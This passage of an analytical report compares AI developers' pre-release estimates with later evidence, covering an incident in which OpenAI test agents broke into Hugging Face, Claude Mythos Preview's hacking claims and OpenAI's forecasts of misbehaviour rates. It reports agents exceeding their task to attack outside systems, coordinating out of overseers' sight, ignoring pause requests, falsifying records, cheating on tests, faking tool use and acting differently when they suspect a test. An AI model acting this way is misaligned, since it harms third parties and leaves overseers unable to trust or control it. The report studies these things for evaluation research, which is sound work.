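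### OpenAI's estimate from two days earlier

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, two days before the breach. It rated Sol High in cybersecurity but not Critical, and reported that the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. OpenAI's later technical report described the intrusion as a successful attack on "hardened production environments".

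This is weaker evidence of understatement than it seems, because the card was about Sol and the research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had published no estimate for that model. One Sol agent reproduced an attack from earlier in the intrusion and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, in one case using a credential from the message board. None of this shows that Sol could have completed the intrusion without the research model.

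The attack also depended on cooperation between agents, which a test of a single agent would not show. METR thinks the agents on the message board reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would also miss the advantage of numbers. If each of 700 independent agents had only a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%, and with a message board the others could then copy its method.

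OpenAI had its own warning before it published the card. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the test and the improvised message board, but they decided that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, they found evidence of the administrator-level compromise. At least one of the agents involved ran the research model, so the incident was not clear evidence about Sol. But it showed that models in OpenAI's tests could find and use new flaws in working software that nobody had told them to target. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

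### Whether earlier tests had shown the ability

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out such an intrusion should not have surprised anyone. It says several benchmarks and expert assessments had already shown that frontier models could find flaws in real software, turn them into working attacks and chain those attacks together. It grants that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

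Epoch AI published this on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was easy to pick out the evidence that pointed the right way. A fairer test is to look only at what was public before 11 July. The system card contained most of it:

| Test of Sol | Result |
|---|---|
| Irregular: current software and devices, no planted flaws | Solved 19 of 197 challenges, none of them in the hardest group |
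| Irregular: multi-stage attack scenarios | Solved 7 of 11 at least once, with an average success rate of 28% |
| AISI: The Last Ones, a weakly defended network | Completed 7 of 10 attempts |
| AISI: Doing Life, a network with antivirus on every machine | Completed none of 10 attempts, but reached step 21 of 23 in three |
| OpenAI: hardened, widely used software, including browsers | Found promising flaws but produced no complete attack |

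The results support Epoch AI on the separate skills. Irregular's 19 successes included new flaws in a widely used database system and a common mobile operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* estimates that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit the database flaw. It also reports that the older GPT-5.5 had found the most severe flaws, so this ability was not new. AISI had also reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks on two small, undefended networks.

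But the testers drew more cautious conclusions about whole attacks. Irregular found Sol weak against hardened targets and at coordinating an operation. AISI judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks when it already had access. OpenAI warned in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, that no benchmark threshold could cover all the ways people might use a model or pair it with other software. The warning was sensible but too general to count as a prediction.

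Some of the evidence that now makes the intrusion look predictable came out only afterwards. Epoch AI mentions a model that tried to get into AISI's own testing systems when it faced an impossible task, but AISI published that case only on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described another model's escape from a test environment only the day before. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, XBOW had seen its agent steal credentials and explore a target's internal messaging system seven months earlier, but reported this only on 22 July.

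A careful reader on 10 July could therefore have expected a frontier model to occasionally find an unknown flaw in real software, and to work its way through a weak network. They would have had much less reason to expect it to do both against a company with a working security team. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so they could not show whether a model would get far before someone stopped it. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level access before anyone stopped them.

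### What the models did and what they could do

Much of the surprise was about the models' behaviour. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about: the number of agents, the amount of unauthorised messaging, the agents' goals, their readiness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. She does not list their skill at breaking into computers.

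In follow-up tests, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the released product's instructions and scaffold. Those instructions don't remove the model's knowledge of hacking. A test of the model in the ordinary product could therefore show almost no attacks, even though a determined user could still get the same model to carry one out.

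Willingness and ability are harder to separate when it comes to cooperation. Investigators were surprised that the agents chose to work together, but organising hundreds of agents, dividing up the work and passing on unfinished projects also takes ability. None of the tests in the table measured whether separate agents could do this without a tool for it. The group was not especially efficient, and agents sometimes blocked each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

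### Cheating and test scores

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute tested, not only OpenAI's, sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%.

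AISI found these attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models would not have helped much, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others.

Cheating would have added 12.6 percentage points to Sol's success rate if all of these attempts had succeeded unnoticed and Sol would otherwise have failed every one of those runs. The effect on AISI's published results is probably close to zero, because AISI reviews the transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

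Agents that knew how to calculate the flags could have scored 100% on the version of ExploitGym that OpenAI was running, even though no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. The system card describes a version with a judge that checks how the model got the flag, so the scores published there may not have had this weakness.

Throwing out every run with cheating can cause the opposite error, an underestimate of what an attacker could do with the model. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face to pass a test should fail its assigned task, because it has not shown that it can exploit the flaw in that task. But it has shown more hacking ability than many of the tasks require, and testers who record only a failure will leave that out of their results.

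### The failures that incidents leave out

The two intrusions are good evidence of the models' minimum ability. In the Hugging Face case, that minimum may be well below what the agents could have done. A large share of them, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs.

The evidence for this case is also better than for the espionage campaign, for which there is only Anthropic's account. Hugging Face investigated the attack independently, and METR examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR had to use Sol for much of the reading, and Sol made mistakes, but the evidence for the main events does not depend on its summaries.

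The attackers got into about one in six of their 30 targets, if "a handful" means five. This success rate is for the whole operation, including the people who chose the targets and checked Claude's work. It could also be too low, since Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude and may not have confirmed every intrusion.

Nothing similar exists for Hugging Face. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attacks but does not count them, and 700 agents working on one target are not 700 separate attempts. The intrusion shows that this group of agents could get into this company, but we can't infer from it how many other companies would have kept them out, or how often one agent would succeed alone.

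Test operators can sometimes supply the missing number. AISI later found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, or about 8%. That rate is an average across models that differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and Sol for the other two. The rate also measures how often the agents went out of bounds, so it can't be used as a success rate for hacking.

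## Claude Mythos Preview: a high estimate checked against later use

In both intrusions, models went further than most readers would have expected from the developers' published assessments. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it rated the model's hacking ability so highly that it gave access only to selected defenders. In this case, several security experts thought the company was exaggerating.

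### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a "leap" in finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now do both better than all but the most skilled people, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

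Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake, such as a program copying incoming data without checking that it fits. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to make the program do something useful to them, such as run their commands, and modern systems have several defences against this. Linux, for example, loads its core code at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. They need a second flaw that reveals where the code is.

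A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to a machine, chaining two to four flaws to gain full control.

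### Turning flaws into attacks

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits is strong. The first two comparisons below are with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and the last is with every other model tested:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits | 2 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | 157 exploited as intended | 15 |
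| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in V8 | Full code execution on 21 | 0 with the same scaffold |

In the Firefox test, both models worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so the result depends only on skill at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts. The other two results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The ExploitBench figure counts a flaw if any of six attempts succeeded. This is generous, but the other models also had six attempts.

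Anthropic ran its own models on all three tests, although ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts. The flaws were already public, so the model might have remembered some answers. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on 12 real thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 in simulation and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, which is a clear lead but far smaller than the tenfold gap on ExploitGym.

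Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the index is stronger evidence of a jump above the trend than of how far apart the two models are.

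Some people had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Epoch AI found that the confusion arose because some testers had used an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through the model's development, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

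The other reason was that many of the benchmarks were saturated. On CyberGym, for example, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the problems had descriptions too vague to solve reliably. A model that can solve all the other problems would score about 95%, and one that can solve 97% of them would score about 92%. Only about three points would separate the two models, although the gap could be wide on a much harder test. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after the announcement, left more room for scores to rise.

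Anthropic's estimate of the model's ability to build exploits therefore held up, but even the low end of its forecast for how long the model's lead would last was probably too long. According to Axios, the company expected another developer to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Less than three months after the announcement, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, which beat even Mythos Preview's successor on the simulated company network.

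### More discoveries and more spending

Organisations using Mythos Preview began reporting many more software flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 of them recorded as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks earlier in the year.

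But the number of flaws people find depends on both how good the model is and how much they search. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an older model has a 1% chance of finding each one in a single run. Ten runs would find about 10 of the flaws, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.1, and 100 runs would find about 63. A new model with twice the chance per run would find only about 18 in ten runs. In this example, running the old model ten times as often finds far more flaws than switching to the new one.

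Spending certainly rose. Carlini and colleagues paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One of those runs found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash the machine. At that price, $100 million would buy about five million runs. Epoch AI therefore thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

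Carlini and colleagues came closest to holding the effort fixed. They gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. This suggests Mythos Preview finds a little over twice as much per run. The budgets may still have differed, because one model may use more tokens per run or cost more per token. Causing a crash also takes some of the skill needed for exploits.

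In a related test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the newer Opus 4.8. Epoch AI considers this test the closest thing to a benchmark for finding flaws on which models can still improve their scores.

### curl and the small open models

One of the most discussed results came from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" flaws. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted only one as a security flaw and rated it low severity (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found flaws in a more advanced way than the AI tools his team had already used. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

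That inference needs some qualification, because curl still had flaws to find. By the end of June the project had disclosed 18, six of them found by AISLE, a security company with its own AI system, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Some of the 18 were probably in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, so it seems to have missed flaws that others found. This is evidence against an overwhelming lead in finding flaws, but it can't show how Mythos Preview would have done with the same effort, because this was one scan and the other tools had worked on curl for months.

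AISLE also tested whether small, cheap models with published weights could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, when he showed them the function that contained it. Only one of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder. Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

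Fort's experiment doesn't support that conclusion. He had already done the searching by picking out the right function and explaining where its data came from. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, makes the same objection. The models also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs when Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. A model that did this across thousands of functions would produce so many false reports that the real flaws would be hard to find. Fort acknowledges that his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. He argues that the surrounding system should do the searching and filtering, and his company sells such a system.

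### Whether slow fixing counts against the model

Critics have also pointed to how few of the flaws anyone has fixed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, analysed the version of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his breakdown:

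| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic (2026) gives another, higher count of fixes on its dashboard, which lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws it says it has reported. In May, the dashboard listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own software.

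A low fix rate is weak evidence about the model's ability to find flaws. Many open-source maintainers have little time, and a flaw takes them as long to fix whether a person or a model reported it. Human checking also delays reports to maintainers. The rate would be useful evidence if maintainers fixed these flaws more slowly than equally severe ones that people had reported to the same projects, since that might mean they found the model's reports unimportant or unconvincing.

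A better measure is whether the findings are real, new and serious. Outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates for Anthropic, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. By contrast, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the curl team rejected 19 of 34 published reports in a later batch, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck links these reports to an Anthropic scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers, which may explain part of the difference.

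Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger. If most are real flaws that someone else reported first, they show that the model can find such flaws, but also that others can. Carlini and colleagues found that Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers seem to disagree with the model more. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, Claude's ratings overstated the share of serious flaws by about 40 percentage points.

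All these figures now combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so they can't measure how good any one model is. They do show that Anthropic's models find many real flaws, and that part of the April claim held. It is still unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI suspects that its advantage was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check that a flaw is real. The later curl reports give some reason to doubt even that advantage.

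The undecided half of the claim matters less for Anthropic's decision to restrict access. Cheng and colleagues write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and the evidence for that ability is much better.

### The comparison that would decide it

To find out how much of the rise in discoveries came from the model, researchers would need to have older and newer models search the same untouched version of the code on the same budget. Mythos Preview was at a disadvantage on curl because earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws. The test would also need to use projects whose flaws were not yet public, so that no model could have learned them in training.

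The researchers would give each model the same scaffold and repeat the search with budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. A budget in dollars suits this question better than one in tokens because it reflects what a defender can afford. Experts would judge which reported flaws were real and how serious they were, without knowing which model had written each report, and the researchers would record how long this took. They could then compare the models' lists of flaws, as XBOW did with GPT-5.

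If Opus 4.6 found most of the same flaws on the same budget, extra spending would be the better explanation for the surge in April and May. If Opus 4.6 stopped finding many new flaws while Mythos Preview kept finding more, Anthropic would have been right about a leap in this skill too. Anthropic is well placed to run the experiment because it has both models and already pays six outside firms to check their findings.

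## OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

In most of the cases so far, nobody had planned to compare the evaluation with the later evidence, so the two often used different tasks, tools or versions of a model. OpenAI planned the comparison from the start in a study it published in June 2026. The study measures how often models misbehave, not what they can do, so it can't show whether anyone overestimated or underestimated a model's abilities. But its design is a good example of how to find out whether an evaluation's estimate was too high or too low.

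### How the simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with a model already in use. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model then grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and the other nine include inventing facts and misreporting what a tool returned.

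The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. The researchers freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions before the release, then apply the same grader to a sample of the new model's real replies. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies and later observed 63.4. The forecast was too low, with a log ratio of ln(36.5/63.4) = −0.55.

Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out evaluations, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but 99 to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test should therefore distort these forecasts less than it distorts standard evaluations.

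The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the 60 forecasts cover the other three models. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample left out business accounts, programming agents and any conversation with an attached file.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides any mistake the graders make both times. If they miss half of all harassment, a forecast can match the later measurement exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

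### Why the forecasts count as blind

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on a public site for research plans on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and they registered the new ones on 20 April. The real conversations they were forecasting had already taken place, from 12 to 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the simulation to match them. They kept the same categories, dates, scoring rule and statistical tests.

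Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about when the team first looked at the results. If OpenAI's account is right, the April forecasts are a fair test of the method. But they don't show how much the method would have helped OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4, because only the March forecasts existed when it made that decision.

The team also made two corrections after seeing the outcomes. One changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000, a copying error, to 267.7. The error had made the simulation look better than it was. The other strengthened one of the methods the simulation was compared with.

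### How well the forecasts did

Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for OpenAI's forecasts, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The correlation also doesn't show whether the forecasts were consistently too high or too low, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

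Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. OpenAI's usual method is to run each model on deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 of the 27 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

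The main hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that each behaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model. It did better in 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, but its average error was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The team's score depends on how probable a forecast made the observed number of cases, so large misses on common behaviours count most. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

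| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | ln(forecast / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −0.04 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +0.32 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | −0.55 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | −0.93 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.26 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | −3.03 |

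The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. This error cancelled out the accuracy gained from the first prediction.

The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage because large changes matter most to a developer. However, the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change this much, and has to use the forecasts for all of them.

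### The calculator hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found after that release that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it beforehand. For GPT-5.4 they forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That rate amounts to nearly 250 cases in a sample of about 700,000 replies, too many for chance to explain the difference.

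There are two ways such a forecast can go wrong. People may talk to the new model about different things, or the simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which the real model runs. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Any difference between those simulated replies and the real ones must come from the simulation, apart from chance. In logarithms, the two parts add up to the whole error:

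ln(forecast / observed) = ln(forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) + ln(rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / observed)

The change in conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking (21 / 2.5).

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they had generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. A simulated browser that behaves differently from the real one could also have contributed, since the habit depends on the browser. The paper describes tools that rely on changing outside information, such as web searches, as one of the difficulties in making a simulation realistic.

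For programming agents, OpenAI now has another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A judge asked to tell real transcripts from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is encouraging, but transcripts can look real and still contain misbehaviour more or less often than real ones do.

### Counting the forecasts that were too low and too high

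The study's headline measure of error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of half the real rate and a forecast of twice the real rate both score 2, so the measure can't show which way the forecasts tended to miss. OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 on this scale. The paper's appendices give exact figures for 38 of the 60 forecasts, which is enough to recover the signs:

| Model | Forecasts | Too low | Too high | Equal |
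|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 24 | 13 | 1 |

Forecasts that were too low outnumber those that were too high by nearly two to one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The true probability is higher because all the forecasts for a model come from one simulation, so they can err in the same direction.

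All nine GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by a factor of 1.5 or more were too low. The mean log ratio over the 20 categories is −0.39, which means the forecasts were typically about a third too low, or a little over a fifth too low if calculator hacking is excluded. Of the eight large misses for GPT-5.2, five were too low and three were too high.

Much of the pattern depends on whether the behaviour was becoming more common:

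| Real rate, compared with the previous model | Too low | Too high | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose (21 cases) | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Fell (17 cases) | 5 | 11 | 1 |

The forecasts tended to underestimate change, as they were mostly too low when misbehaviour rose and too high when it fell. Some of this pattern is due to chance in sampling. If a sample of real replies happens to contain unusually many cases of a rare behaviour, the rate will seem to have risen and the forecast will seem too low. Chance has less effect on the measured rates of common behaviours, but the forecast for fabricating facts, which is a common behaviour, still missed a rise.

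The forecasts tended to be too low, but the evidence doesn't establish a constant bias that OpenAI could correct by multiplying every forecast by the same number. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because it means the model misbehaves more than the developer expected.

### Forecasts still waiting for a score

OpenAI has kept publishing such forecasts, but checking them has been harder. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the rules on harassment. OpenAI warned of "significant biases" and expected the real rates to be lower, because the simulation left out the other safeguards around the model. In July, OpenAI wrote in the card for GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much.

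The new card forecasts 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it reports no significant difference in harassment between simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore presumably comes from a change in how harassment was measured. OpenAI promised to prioritize checking earlier forecasts in future cards.

The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's staff used it for programming, and monitoring of that use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI did not give numbers for the two increases in the text, so it is unclear whether any remaining error was an overestimate or an underestimate.

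The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a new forecast but does not score the ones for Sol. In 54,218 simulated programming tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. If suspicion makes Astra behave better, the forecast will be too low. The result was about the same without the tasks where either model expressed suspicion, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

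Outsiders can make their own forecasts from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a set of conversations that people donated in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Outsiders also can't score their forecasts without OpenAI, because only the company has the conversations needed to check them.

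### What a capability version would need

OpenAI suggests that the same method could simulate "any deployment-time model property". This seems plausible for ordinary use. A developer could have the new model answer last month's programming questions, check how many answers work, and repeat the check on real answers after release. The method is much less suited to estimating the most a skilled attacker could get from a model. Few ordinary conversations involve an expert attack, and OpenAI's simulation can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

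A forecast of that upper limit would need a target specific enough for someone else to measure. For example, a developer could predict on release day that the best of five outside teams will solve 60 of 100 unpublished hacking tasks within six months, using any scaffold and up to $100 per attempt. Because the forecast allows any scaffold, tools that appear during those six months would count towards the result.

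The developer would have to record its prediction before release and leave it unchanged, as OpenAI did with its March forecasts and as the forecasters of the Active Site trial did before seeing its results. It would also have to set the date and method of the later measurement in advance. The GPT-5.5 forecasts show that a developer that improves its test can score its earlier predictions only if it keeps a working copy of the old test or runs both versions for a while. An outside body could hold the tasks and grade the results, so that the developer could neither train on the tasks nor choose a favourable moment to measure.

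One forecast would be weak evidence of bias. With 20 independent forecasts, at least 15 would have to miss in the same direction to give good evidence of a tendency (p = 0.04). If a developer's forecasts were too low 70% of the time, only about 42% of sets of 20 forecasts would meet that threshold. Several developers would probably have to use the same design over several releases, and each would have to commit in advance to publishing its score whatever the result. Williams and colleagues did publish the failure of their main hypothesis, and the figures needed to count the misses on each side.

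## What the cases show together, and how selection distorts the record

The table compares sixteen estimates from the earlier cases with the evidence that came later. The first nine concern what skilled or well-funded users can do with a model, the next five concern ordinary use, and the last two fit neither description.

| Estimate | Target quantity | Later evidence | Sign | Strength of evidence | Best rival explanation |
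|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's scores on word problems | Most a skilled user could get | Worked examples in the prompt | Too low | Strong | The technique came later |
| Anthropic's tests up to 2024 | Most a skilled user could get | Anthropic's own admission | Too low | Strong for the sign, none for the size | The missing prompts made little difference |
| OpenAI's hacking tests of GPT-5 | Most a skilled attacker could get | XBOW's agent, live contests | Too low | Moderate | XBOW's scaffold did much of the work |
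| AISI's hacking tests with small token budgets | What a well-funded attacker could get | AISI's retests with larger budgets | Too low | Strong | AISI stated the budget, so only careless readers erred |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What a capable team could get | The espionage campaign | Probably too low | Weak | A stricter meaning of "mostly autonomous" |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol | Most a skilled attacker could get | The Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear | Weak | Another model did most of the hacking |
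| Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits | Most a skilled user could get | Later benchmarks | Held up | Strong | The model remembered public flaws |
| Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws | Most a skilled user could get | Partners' discoveries, curl | Unclear | Weak | Much more spending on searches |
| AISI's weakly defended networks | Attacks on well-secured companies | Sol's failures on Zero Energy | Too high | Moderate | Sol had too few tokens |
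| SWE-bench Verified scores | Patches that maintainers would merge | METR's maintainer study | Too high | Strong | Models had no chance to revise |
| Developers' forecasts of time saved | Time AI saves experienced developers | METR's first trial | Too high | Moderate | Developers held back tasks that suited AI |
| Forecasts of novices' laboratory work | Novices' success with models | Active Site's trial | Too high | Moderate | Forecasters misjudged the laboratory, not the models |
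| Models' scores on medical cases | Diagnoses by the public with a model | The Oxford trial | Too high | Strong | Participants were acting, not ill |
| OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour | Rates in ordinary ChatGPT use | Real replies | More often too low | Weak | One faulty simulation caused many misses |
| GPT-4's bar exam percentile | Rank among people who sit the exam | Recalculation from July scores | Too high | Strong | "Test takers" included February candidates |
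| METR's time horizons | Length of METR's own kind of task | METR's revised tasks | Mixed | Weak | Chance, and errors common to both tests |

### Whether the sign depends on the target

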